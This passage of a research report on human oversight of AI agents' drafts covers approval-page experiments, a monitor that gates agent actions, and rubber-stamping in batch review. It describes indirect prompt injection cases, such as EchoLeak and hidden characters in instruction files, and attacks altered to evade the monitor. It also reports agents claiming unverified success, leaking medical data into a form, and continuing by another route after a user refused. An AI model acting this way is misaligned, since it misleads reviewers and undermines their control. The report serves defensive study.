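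Projects merged 28.3 percent of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0 percent of the others. The mismatched ones they merged took 55.8 hours on average, compared with 16.0 for the others. Copilot accounts for much of the difference in acceptance, so that difference doesn't by itself show that reviewers notice bad descriptions and lose trust. Copilot opened 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and projects merged only eight of them. Without Copilot, projects merged about 62 percent of the mismatched pull requests and 83 percent of the rest, which reduces the gap from 52 points to about 20.

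Some of the rejected pull requests were probably ones that an agent opened and never finished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for empty diffs and for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". A reviewer would close an empty pull request whatever its description. The link between mismatch and rejection remained after Gong and colleagues controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change, but an agent that describes its work badly may also have done worse work.

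Agents do better on other measures. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports that, on one measure, the average semantic similarity between description and code was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) reports that agents describe the individual steps of a change better than people do, but people summarise the whole pull request better. Both papers use text similarity, which shows whether a description is about the right subject but not whether its claims are true.

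### Four versions of an approval page

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can see more than a short description. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each person one of four approval pages. Each person decided on 12 requests from an agent working on email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, for 960 decisions in total. Six of the requests were harmless, and the other six would have broken the user's instructions.

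The simplest page showed a short description of the action. The next added the exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done.

The fourth page, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the decision. It quoted the user's restriction at the top. Below that, it showed the exact action next to the file's history, and a statement above the buttons combined the two. In the auditor example, the reviewer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The page didn't label this a violation, and the reviewer could open the recorded events behind the statement.

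| Approval page | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

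Harmful approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first page to the last. More information accounts for 22.5 of those points and the better arrangement for the other 8.3.

The ledger's effect on harmful approvals is uncertain. After adjusting for the kind of task, its length, the order of the requests and repeated decisions by the same person, Hossain and colleagues estimate 7.9 points fewer harmful approvals with the ledger, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The time saved, about five seconds per decision, is somewhat clearer. Participants found both detailed pages much more demanding than the short description. When harmful requests depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 with the ledger and 7 of 30 with the log.

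Half of the requests in the study were harmful, which gave participants good reason to be suspicious. A firm would see far fewer harmful requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are harmful. At the study's rates, reviewers would approve five or six of the harmful requests with the short description and two or three with the ledger. They would also refuse about 83 harmless requests with the short description and about 140 with the ledger. Using the ledger instead of the short description would therefore prevent about three more harmful actions and hold up nearly 60 more harmless ones. The real numbers would differ, because people who rarely see a harmful request probably refuse fewer requests of both kinds.

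Hossain and colleagues didn't publish an analysis plan before collecting the data, and they describe the results as exploratory. The volunteers judged invented requests and had nothing of their own at stake. Even so, the improvement at each step from the first page to the third is good evidence that a short description isn't enough.

### Whether software can write the statement

Every statement on the ledger page was correct in the experiment, but in real use a monitoring program would have to work out each statement from its own records. The monitor logs the agent's calls and ignores what the agent writes about them. It treats each file the agent creates as derived from everything the agent used to make it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoice rows, whatever the agent names it. The monitor then compares the proposed action with the user's instructions and classifies it as allowed,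 a violation or unknown.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor without human reviewers. Of 120 harmful actions, it flagged 107, missed seven and classified six as unknown. It also raised five false alarms on 120 harmless actions. It flagged 38 of the 40 violations that were visible in the action itself, but 69 of the 80 that depended on earlier steps. When the researchers removed the links between files, it flagged 48 of those 80.

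The researchers also used the monitor as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknown cases. In 120 runs with planted text, an agent using Llama-3.1-8B carried out a harmful action 52 times without the gate and six times with it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 58 and seven. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks with the gate. Both models are small and much weaker than the ones people used in agents in late 2026, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves.

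The monitor performs much worse when its records have gaps. When it could see only part of what the agent did, it flagged 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. The gate blocked unknown cases, so the agent completed only 77 percent of its harmless tasks. A small firm whose agent works across a mailbox, a bank and a code platform might well have such gaps.

Even a complete list of actions may not describe the result. *AgentSWE* notes that a log entry marked as completed doesn't prove that the files ended up in the intended state. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw this problem when a participant added two side dishes to a pizza order that an agent was preparing. The agent's log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A page avoids this problem if it reads the cart directly, or the order as the bank has stored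 it.

Nobody has tested what reviewers do when the monitor is wrong. Hossain and colleagues warn that people could trust a confident but false statement without checking it, and propose an experiment with deliberately false statements. Until someone runs it, the 24.2 percent figure applies only to a monitor that makes no mistakes.

### Faster, more confident and still wrong

After the aquarium task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to make an agent's finished work easier to check. They first gave twelve people, eight of them from the earlier study, three kinds of summary: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required, together with the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized that it was wrong 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked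 text and 65 percent with the checklist. These figures are only a rough comparison because each summary came with different tasks.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. Others pointed to the evidence on the page, although it didn't support the answer. The flowchart, which focused most on the steps, did worst. Approving "Pay the overdue invoice" has the same weakness, because the plan makes sense and the mistake is in how the agent carried it out.

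The researchers then built a page that linked the checklist and the assumptions to the agent's log and screenshots, and tested it on twelve new people. Each person judged eight finished answers, four with the new page and four with an ordinary log. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary log | New page |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
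| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new page made people faster at finding errors and more confident when they missed them, but not meaningfully more accurate. These results are very uncertain because only twelve people took part. The interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the increase in confidence barely excludes it.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks next to completed requirements contributed to the false confidence. They had prepared the checklist from the agent's own account, so any requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met also got a green check mark. Hossain and colleagues, by contrast, took their statements from recorded events and left the judgment to the reviewer. The two studies also used different tasks and measures of confidence, so they don't show which of these differences matters.

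People can become falsely confident even without a summary. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the supplied tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

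In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something beyond running the required tests, but in 23 cases these extra checks were too general to help, such as rerunning the given example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to calculate what a customer owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have revealed this, because the balance should be zero, but a test with a cancelled charge would not. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

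Participants who recognised the defect spent 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. Participants did better in the second half of the study, after seeing their earlier results, and fixed 51 percent of the hidden defects, up from 28 percent. Their confidence hardly changed and they checked about as often as before, but their checks were better aimed.

A visible failure may also make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The defects also varied in difficulty, with participants fixing between 8 and 75 percent of them depending on the task.

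This study didn't compare summaries, but a line such as "all tests passed" works much like a summary because it is true, easy to read and only weakly related to whether the code does what the user needs.

### When a summary helps

According to Hossain and colleagues, earlier research found that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI's answers, unless the explanations make those answers cheaper to check. A summary that gives the reviewer something quick to look at can therefore help. One that gives only a conclusion invites the reviewer to skip the check. For the accounts agent, the difference might look like this:

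| Draft | Conclusion only | Summary that helps with checking | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | "Bank details verified." | "The last three payments to this supplier went to a different account", with a link to them | Compare the two account numbers and phone the supplier |
| Parser fix | "Fixes the date bug. All tests pass." | "All 20 test invoices put the day first. No test puts the month first." | Ask for the missing test |
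| Reply | "Confirms payment to the supplier." | "Promises payment today. Nobody has approved the payment yet." | Decide on the payment first |

The agent that copied the account number from a forged invoice could also write the first line in the payment row. Software could produce the better version by comparing the order with the firm's earlier payments, without any input from the model.

Yang and colleagues recommend that a report state which version the agent checked, under what conditions, where the evidence is and what remains unchecked. One agent in their collection tested a plugin using a stand-in for the program it belonged to, then told the user that it should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it. An honest report would have said that the test succeeded but that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether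 such reports lead to better decisions.

An agent could avoid false claims by marking every statement as uncertain, but the employee would then have to check everything, as if there were no summary. Listing every assumption would also make the summary less useful. Participants in the aquarium study wanted to know that the agent had guessed a price, but forty trivial assumptions listed alongside it would make that guess hard to notice.

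Yang and colleagues suggest focusing on the claims that determine what the reviewer accepts, merges or deploys. For the 4,200-euro payment, the most important claim is the account number. If the page shows it next to the number from the last payment, the employee can check it in a few seconds.

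## Hidden contents in drafts that people commit

An employee who distrusts the agent's summary can ignore it and open the draft itself. This helps only if the screen shows everything in the draft, and mail programs and code viewers leave a good deal out to keep things readable. They show a link as its label and a long recipient list as the first few names, and some characters don't appear at all. For the small firm, the gap might look like this:

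| What the draft hides | What the employee sees | What happens after the commit |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the program doesn't display | A two-line reply | The supplier also receives a passage about other suppliers' prices |
| Characters that look alike | The supplier's usual address | The reply goes to a stranger |
| An added recipient | "Supplier and 2 others" | An outsider gets a copy |
| A link whose label differs from its target | "View statement" | The supplier lands on a fraudster's page |
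| A small change in a large diff | 900 lines that tidy up the parser | One line makes the parser skip a check on account numbers |
| An attachment made from private data | A file named "totals" | The recipient gets every invoice row |

The agent's summary could be accurate but incomplete in all six cases. Hashing the payload doesn't help either, because the hash covers the hidden part too.

An agent can also put hidden contents in a draft by mistake, without an attacker. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that books a health appointment and then a flight, and copies the user's recent heart surgery from the first task into the flight's "special requests" field. A user who checks only the date, price and destination would send the airline this medical information.

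### Text that the agent mistakes for an instruction

Attackers usually tamper with drafts through indirect prompt injection, planting an instruction in something the agent reads instead of addressing the agent directly. A language model receives the user's request, a supplier's email, an attached invoice and any web page it opens all as text, and it can't reliably tell which text is an instruction to follow and which is only material to work on. If the agent follows the planted instruction, the result ends up in the draft.

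If the agent can't commit, the attacker still needs a person's click, so a draft that looks ordinary serves the attacker best. Li and colleagues argue that delegation makes that click easier to get, because people who have given an agent a task ask whether it is done instead of whether it is safe, which is what they would ask about an unexpected email.

Before their experiment, Li and colleagues tested their attacks on several models. The attacks succeeded 98.9 percent of the time with GPT-4o and at least 93 percent with every model. Late 2026 models are much stronger, and the researchers designed the attacks themselves, so these rates are weak evidence about current products.

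A user can also authorise an injection by accident. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user telling an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which include anything an outsider has written there.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security published a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called EchoLeak. A single incoming email could cause the assistant to include internal data in its answer in a way that sent the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw on its servers and reported that no customers were affected.

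Pillar Security showed in March 2025 that invisible characters in the instruction files that Copilot and Cursor read could lead the agents to add harmful code. Reviewers couldn't see these characters, but they could find the harmful code by reading closely. According to Pillar, both vendors replied that users are responsible for reviewing what the agents suggest. In May, GitHub began showing a warning on files that contain hidden text.

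### The Bybit theft

The best-documented case of people committing something different from what they saw did not involve an AI agent. On 21 February 2025, the crypto exchange Bybit was moving ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, from an offline (cold) wallet to one connected to the internet. The cold wallet was a Safe, and at least three people had to sign the transfer.

Bybit (2025) announced that day that this had been a routine, scheduled transfer and that an attack had "masked the signing interface". In a post quoted in Kitco News' *Bybit exchange loses $1.4 billion in ETH to hackers* (2025), the exchange said the screen displayed the correct address while the attack changed the underlying program on the ledger. The signers had approved a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit put the loss at more than 400,000 ether and related tokens, worth over $1.5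 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea.

The Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) found that the attackers had taken over a wallet software developer's computer, which led to the proposal of a "disguised malicious transaction". Outside researchers found no flaw in Safe's contracts or source code. Bybit (2025) said in a press release of 27 February that two firms of investigators had found no sign of intrusion in its own systems. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the altered web page targeted only certain Bybit wallets, so other customers would have seen nothing unusual.

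Several of the controls described earlier in this report worked. The signers had the authority to sign, enough of them did, and each signature matched the transaction that ran. But the screen did not accurately show the transaction. Having several signers gave little protection because they all relied on the same web page, so the attackers needed to compromise only one program. A firm that asks two employees to approve a payment on the agent's own approval page has the same weakness.

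The signers could also have checked the transaction on a hardware wallet, a small device that stores the signing key and can display what it is about to sign. An investigator at the analysis firm Chainalysis told Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* that they approved without verifying the full details on it. But the devices may not have shown them much useful information. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the signers could have seen. Some devices can't show the fields of such a transaction at all. On those that can, the false version differed slightly from the real one, in data that people can't read. Bybit had also approved a genuine transaction of a similar type a month before. Rivas and colleagues don't know which devices the signers used, so they are inferring what the signers could have seen.

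Bybit's AI system for inspecting suspicious withdrawals didn't help either. Communications of the ACM reports that the system probably didn't cover the developer's computer or the changed web page. Safe has since added a check that rejects a proposed transaction if the signature doesn't match it. According to the same article, investigators had recovered or frozen about 40 million dollars, less than 3 percent of the loss.

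### How rarely people notice a misleading agent

Li and colleagues tested whether people notice when an agent works against them. They recruited 303 adults through Prolific, a service that finds paid research participants. About four in ten worked in IT or other technical jobs. Each person completed three of nine simulated tasks with an agent's help, using realistic material such as a working mail program, job applications or a code repository. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task. In one task it favoured a particular job candidate, in another it recommended a malicious software package whose name resembled a real one, and in a third it added ten dollars to one ride company's price so that a competitor looked cheaper.

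Participants didn't know that the study concerned security. Afterwards the researchers asked neutrally whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Each person saw one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Noticed something |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder next to every answer | 20.0% |
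| An alert that interrupted the work when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

Only 2.7 percent correctly described the attack, apparently in the group with the starting notice. The figure seems to have been 17.2 percent with the interrupting alert. Li and colleagues call both numbers perception rates in one place, but they don't match the rates in the table. Even when software stopped people at the suspicious output, they reported nothing odd three-quarters of the time.

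The paper gives two sets of group sizes, one almost equal (101, 103 and 99 people) and one lopsided (183, 60 and 60), and only the lopsided set fits its overall rate of 14.1 percent. If that set is right, people probably weren't assigned to warnings purely at random, which weakens the comparison between warnings. The paper also counts 85 people, or 28 percent, as having perceived an attack, so the rates in the table are probably shares of tasks, not people. If so, more than a quarter of participants perceived an attack in at least one of their three tasks, which is still poor but not as low as 8.6 percent.

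The interrupting alert helped most when people could check the output quickly:

| Task | With the starting notice | With the interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Write a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answer a question from web sources | 9.8% | 50% |
| Compare two rides | 7.9% | 15% |
| Handle email | 9.3% | 15% |

An odd word in a cover letter is easy to see, but someone has to look up the price of a ride elsewhere to find out that it costs ten dollars less than the agent claims.

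Alerts also had a drawback, because people who saw reminders or alerts but still missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards. One said the warnings "improved my overall sense of safety". A badge on an approval page showing that software has scanned the draft might reassure employees in the same way.

Participants who had rated themselves good at spotting AI problems noticed attacks about as often as the rest (8.0 against 8.9 percent). Technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than others (6.8 against 9.6 percent under the starting notice), and none of them noticed the malicious software package. Li and colleagues call this an expert's paradox, but the gaps are small and they report no significance test for them. The difference by education is larger, with people who had a master's degree or doctorate noticing attacks 4.6 percent of the time and others 10.7 percent.

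Of the people who distrusted the agent's answers during a task, 23 percent noticed, compared with 7 percent of those who trusted them. Li and colleagues interpret this as a habit of scepticism protecting people. But someone who spots a strange answer will trust it less, so the noticing may have caused the distrust.

The study measured what people noticed while trying to finish a task, without having to approve or reject a draft. A reviewer who has to make that decision probably looks harder. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had to make it and did better even with the simplest approval page, but they saw harmful requests unusually often. An employee who approves an agent's drafts between other duties probably falls between the two groups.

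Li and colleagues suggest training people with simulated attacks. In the two groups with stronger warnings, over 90 percent of the participants who had noticed something said they would be more cautious in future, but this is only a stated intention. The study of hidden code defects described in the last section gives somewhat better support for training, since its participants fixed more defects after seeing their earlier results.

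### Showing everything the draft contains

The program that commits the action can build the approval page from the stored payload, without using any text or layout from the agent. This is easy for a payment, because an order has only a few fields. For an email, the program can show the whole message as plain text next to the formatted version, which reveals hidden passages. The employee would then have to read the message twice, so it makes more sense to show just the passages that appear in only one version.

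Software can also delete invisible characters or replace them with a visible mark. Deleting them suits most business email, but some languages and many emoji need them to display correctly. Marking is better for code, because deleting characters changes the program. GitHub puts a warning on the file and leaves the reviewer to judge it, but the reviewer may not know what a hidden character is for. If the software cleans the text after the employee approves it, the payload no longer matches what the employee approved.

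Look-alike characters need a different check. A program can flag a name that mixes two alphabets, but that misses an address with one ordinary letter added. Comparing the address with the firm's past correspondence catches both. A line such as "You have never written to this address" is easier to act on than a highlighted character, but it will appear for every new customer, so people may learn to ignore it.

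The draft should show every recipient, including blind copies, and the full address of every link. Long addresses are hard to read, so the page could show the site's name separately. A reviewer could still miss links that redirect from a trusted site to another site, the weakness OpenAI found in lists of trusted sites. Chat programs may also fetch a link before anyone has read the draft, as with the previews described earlier.

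### Comparing the draft with the request

Displaying everything doesn't help much with a 900-line diff, but software can point out what the user didn't ask for. For the employee's reply to the supplier about one invoice, a useful page would flag a recipient who wasn't in the conversation, or a link that appeared in neither the request nor the supplier's email. For the parser fix, it could list changes outside the parser, new software components and new network addresses.

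Software can check a draft against the user's request only as well as the request's wording allows. "Fix this bug" doesn't specify which files the agent may touch, and software that flags every file the user didn't name flags nearly everything. Wang and colleagues observe that a second language model asked to judge whether an action fits the request has to work from the same vague wording, and that planted text may manipulate the second model too. Fixed rules for recipients, account numbers and components avoid that problem, but they can't be used to judge whether a changed line of code is sensible.

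Checking an agent's actions against the user's instructions works much better when those instructions include explicit restrictions. When Hossain and colleagues removed this check from their monitoring program, it caught 30 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69, and its false alarms on 120 harmless actions rose from five to 15. A general warning about sensitive data was a poor substitute for a specific instruction such as "send the auditor only the totals".

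### Checking on a second device

If the computer that displays the draft might show the employee false details, a second display can reveal the mismatch. Many banks already show the amount and payee in a phone app before the customer confirms a payment. The app gets those details from the order the bank received, so an agent that has tampered with the page on the office computer can't change what the phone shows.

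The Bybit theft shows that checking on a second device works only if the device gets its information by a separate route and displays it in a form people can read, and the user compares it with something. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler wallet, able only to make ordinary transfers, would have produced readable requests and might have prevented the theft. They also propose an internal service that checks every transaction against fixed policies. Both ideas, like a list of permitted payees, limit what a payload can do, so the reviewer has less to decipher.

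The employee also needs a record independent of the invoice. The phone would accurately display the fraudster's account number from the forged invoice, so the employee has to compare that number with earlier payments.

Checking a draft on a second device helps less with email and code. A phone opening the same draft from the same mailbox probably hides the same text, because its mail program also formats the message for reading. Pull requests already have part of this protection, since GitHub's servers, rather than the agent, produce the diff.

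### Tracking where the data came from

None of these checks catches the attachment in the auditor example, because only the file's origin made sending it wrong. Hossain and colleagues point out that highlighting the recipient is enough if the violation is visible in the action itself, but not if it depends on what the agent did earlier. The employee could open the file and would probably recognise raw invoice rows. They would be less likely to notice confidential data in a spreadsheet with several sheets, or one sentence from a confidential document in a summary.

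To be cautious, their monitor treats a new file as derived from everything the agent used to make it. A file of honest totals therefore also counts as derived from the raw rows, so the monitor has to work out whether the agent only added the rows up or passed them on. When the researchers changed the attacks to evade the monitor, it caught 60 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps. When used as a gate, it let 12 harmful actions through in 120 runs, twice as many as before.

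Few products offer such protection. Wang and colleagues counted eight academic papers on a closely related idea, labelling data by how far a system should trust it, but found it in none of the 21 agent products they examined in April 2026. They blame this less on the effort involved than on the fact that users don't naturally think of their files as having labels. A system could assign some labels itself. For example, the firm's accounting program could label a file as containing customers' invoices before the agent reads it.

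## Whether approving in batches leads to rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping means approving an action without a check that could have led to refusing it. Suppose the small firm's employee has been busy all week and finds 30 payment orders waiting on Friday afternoon. Reviewing them all at once saves time, but if one comes from a forged invoice, the employee may reach it after twenty good orders and no longer be looking for problems.

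A high approval rate is poor evidence of rubber-stamping. If 97 percent of an agent's drafts are fine, a careful reviewer will approve 97 percent of them. To show that people rubber-stamp, a researcher has to know which drafts should have been rejected or watch how reviewers check them. One cause of rubber-stamping is approval fatigue, which agent companies report, but time pressure, misleading summaries, or having no stake in the outcome can also lead to it.

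### Three practices called batching

People use the word "batching" for three practices with different risks:

| Practice | What the employee does on Friday | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sitting | Opens the 30 orders in turn and decides on each | One interruption instead of 30 | Attention may fade, and Monday's order has waited four days |
| One click | Looks over the list and presses "Approve all" | It takes seconds | Nothing makes the employee look at any single order |
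| Comparison | Sorts the orders by supplier and reads each group together | A changed account number stands out | A mistake that the whole group shares looks normal |

Reviewing payments in one sitting spares the employee interruptions. Someone who stops other work 30 times a week to approve a payment has to find the supplier's file and recall the firm's balance each time. In a single Friday review, both stay open on the screen.

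Batch approval is familiar from banking, where an employee can release a file of 60 payments with one signature. This is sound if the employee has already checked the payments, but the bank's record looks the same if they haven't. Batching also makes a lapse more damaging, because one careless click can release all 60 payments, while releasing them separately would take 60 careless clicks. If the tick boxes start out ticked, a payment nobody looked at goes out, as it would at the end of a veto period, but if they start unticked, it stays in the queue.

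The best argument for batching is that some mistakes are visible only when drafts are compared. Two orders for the same invoice may each be correct on their own, and the employee can find the duplicate only by seeing both. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs. One of their remedies is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. Wang and colleagues describe a similar idea in IsolateGPT, a research system that bundles related operations into one decision to reduce the number of prompts while keeping each operation visible.

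Comparing orders within a batch can also mislead a reviewer. Twelve orders with the same forged account number look consistent, so the page should also compare them with payments from before the batch.

### Experiments on how often people check

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of batched and one-at-a-time approval of agent actions. Such an experiment would give several groups the same staged actions, containing the same known mistakes. One group would decide on each action as it arrived. The others would decide on all of them in one sitting, either with one click or with similar items shown side by side. Researchers would count the mistakes each group caught and the good actions it refused. Several existing studies would need only one more condition to make this comparison.

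Among the indirect evidence, controlled experiments on approving agents' work deserve the most weight. Records of real reviewers come next, because they show how people behave but not why. People's reports of their own habits are weaker, and the weight of evidence from other fields depends on how similar the work is to approving agents' actions. A simulation without people deserves the least weight.

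Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared checking an agent's work once at the end with checking it at intervals. Forty-eight people from a university community supervised agents that filled a shopping basket (8 steps), edited images (12 steps) or cooked in a video game (16 steps). The agent made an error in six of each person's seven trials. Once the person found the error, the agent redid everything from the faulty step onwards. A formula placed the intermediate checks to minimise the expected total time, given how often the agent erred and how long checking and redoing took.

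The intermediate checks cut the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds. They shortened tasks by about 29 percent when the error came early and lengthened them by 4.5 percent when it came late. Each check also took 38 percent less time because people only had to consider the latest steps, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks.

This study supports smaller batches when the items depend on each other, because a wrong step spoils the steps after it. An error in one of thirty payments to different suppliers doesn't affect the others, so smaller batches would save much less time there. The main results are times and preferences, which don't show whether people missed more errors under one schedule than another. Participants also encountered an error in nearly every trial, so they had little opportunity to become complacent.

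Yan (2026) measured which agent actions people let through in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In the experiment, 113 US adults who didn't work in software supervised a simulated agent through the same day of 18 actions, which included emails, an airport trip and its aftermath. Eleven actions were necessary for the agent's assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

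Some participants approved or refused each action themselves. For others, a language model let eight of the necessary actions through and left the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, for the participant to decide. The rest first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

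| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts per person | Overreaching actions approved when the agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
| A model decides on some | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| The person sets rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

Some of the approvals in the 40.3 percent may have been deliberate. Yan counts an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not it does harm. With individual approval, 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, and many were probably glad it did. Only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call, the approval rate is 32 percent.

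Participants had also answered questions about their preferences before the simulated day. In the group that set rules, 56 prompts concerned overreaching actions that the person had earlier said the agent should never take, and people approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds when they saw the action in context, but this is still better evidence of weak scrutiny than the overall rate because it compares people's approvals with their own stated wishes.

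People who saw ten prompts with the model's help didn't refuse more than people who saw 18 without it, which suggests that frequent prompts weren't the main problem. The first group also had more time for each prompt, about 12 seconds compared with eight, based on dividing the average time by the number of prompts. The difference between 40 and 46 percent may be chance, but the results don't suggest that fewer prompts made people more careful. People may assume that a system that rarely prompts them has already dealt with anything dangerous, though the experiment didn't test this.

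The 66.8 percent in the group with rules is harder to interpret. These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and the table includes only the overreaching actions that those rules sent back to them. The people most opposed to an action may have chosen "never" and so dropped out of the count. Nineteen of the 35 joined in a later round of recruitment that placed everyone in this group, though Yan got a similar result for blocked overreach without them. All participants knew that the day was simulated and involved no real money or messages.

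### Reviewers over several months

An eleven-minute experiment can't show what happens to someone who reviews the same agent's work for half a year. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests in the AIDev collection. They wrote 11,429 reviews in total over about seven months of 2025. A GitHub review can approve a change, request revisions or only comment.

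Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews at the midpoint in time and found that approvals rose from 30.1 percent of reviews in the earlier half to 36.8 percent in the later half. Fifty-two percent of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, and 28 percent approved less often. From the first tenth of reviews to the last, requests for revisions fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and comments on specific lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

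The agents may have written better code, since their makers updated them during the year. Yu and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller. From January, approval of people's pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8 percent to 29.1 percent in June, while approval of agents' rose from 30.7 percent to 41.7 percent in July. But better agents would produce that pattern too. The fall in comments is also ambiguous, because reviewers write less when they find nothing wrong.

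Yu and colleagues' best argument uses a statistical model that separates a reviewer's experience from the date. Approval rose with the number of reviews the person had already done and hardly at all with the date, whereas improvements in the agents should have made it rise with the date. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, which makes the two effects hard to separate, and half of the reviewers had done no more than 17 reviews. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish the cause without a measure of the code's quality.

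The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog rather than longer reading. A researcher could use the same records to check whether people get less careful within a sitting, by finding runs of reviews that one person submitted within minutes of each other and comparing the first in each run with the tenth. Yu and colleagues didn't do this.

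Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 64 (61 percent) said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 65 of 97 (67 percent) said the same, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

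The 61 percent figure may overstate the problem, because it counts anyone who often approves even one kind of action without a close look, and some of these actions are harmless in most projects. Thirty-six percent of respondents often approved access to the internet or outside services this way, and 21 percent did so for requests to read passwords or other sensitive files. The answers are also self-reported, and the question was about requests during a run, not finished drafts or batches. One finding does favour reviewing concrete results, as developers who read diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other sensitive kinds of action without close review.

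Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents. This doesn't mean that warnings cause carelessness, because people who give agents more freedom may also follow the news about them more closely. But it is doubtful that training on the risks would be enough.

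In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners report that they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when work was urgent. Refusing didn't always stop the agent. After one person refused several requests, it continued by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. If a refusal leads to more requests, approving becomes the quickest way to get back to work. A system that learns from past approvals would also learn from those made in a hurry.

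Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports of file damage and attacks, and in 105 of them the way users reviewed actions was part of the problem. In 80 of these, the user had switched on a mode that approves everything. This is the most extreme form of batch approval, because it covers actions the agent hasn't proposed yet. In 31 of the 105, the user had approved a prompt that showed a command without its effect on their files (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

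### Rare targets, repeated warnings and insurance claims

Reviewers of agents' drafts will mostly see good ones, and people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did.

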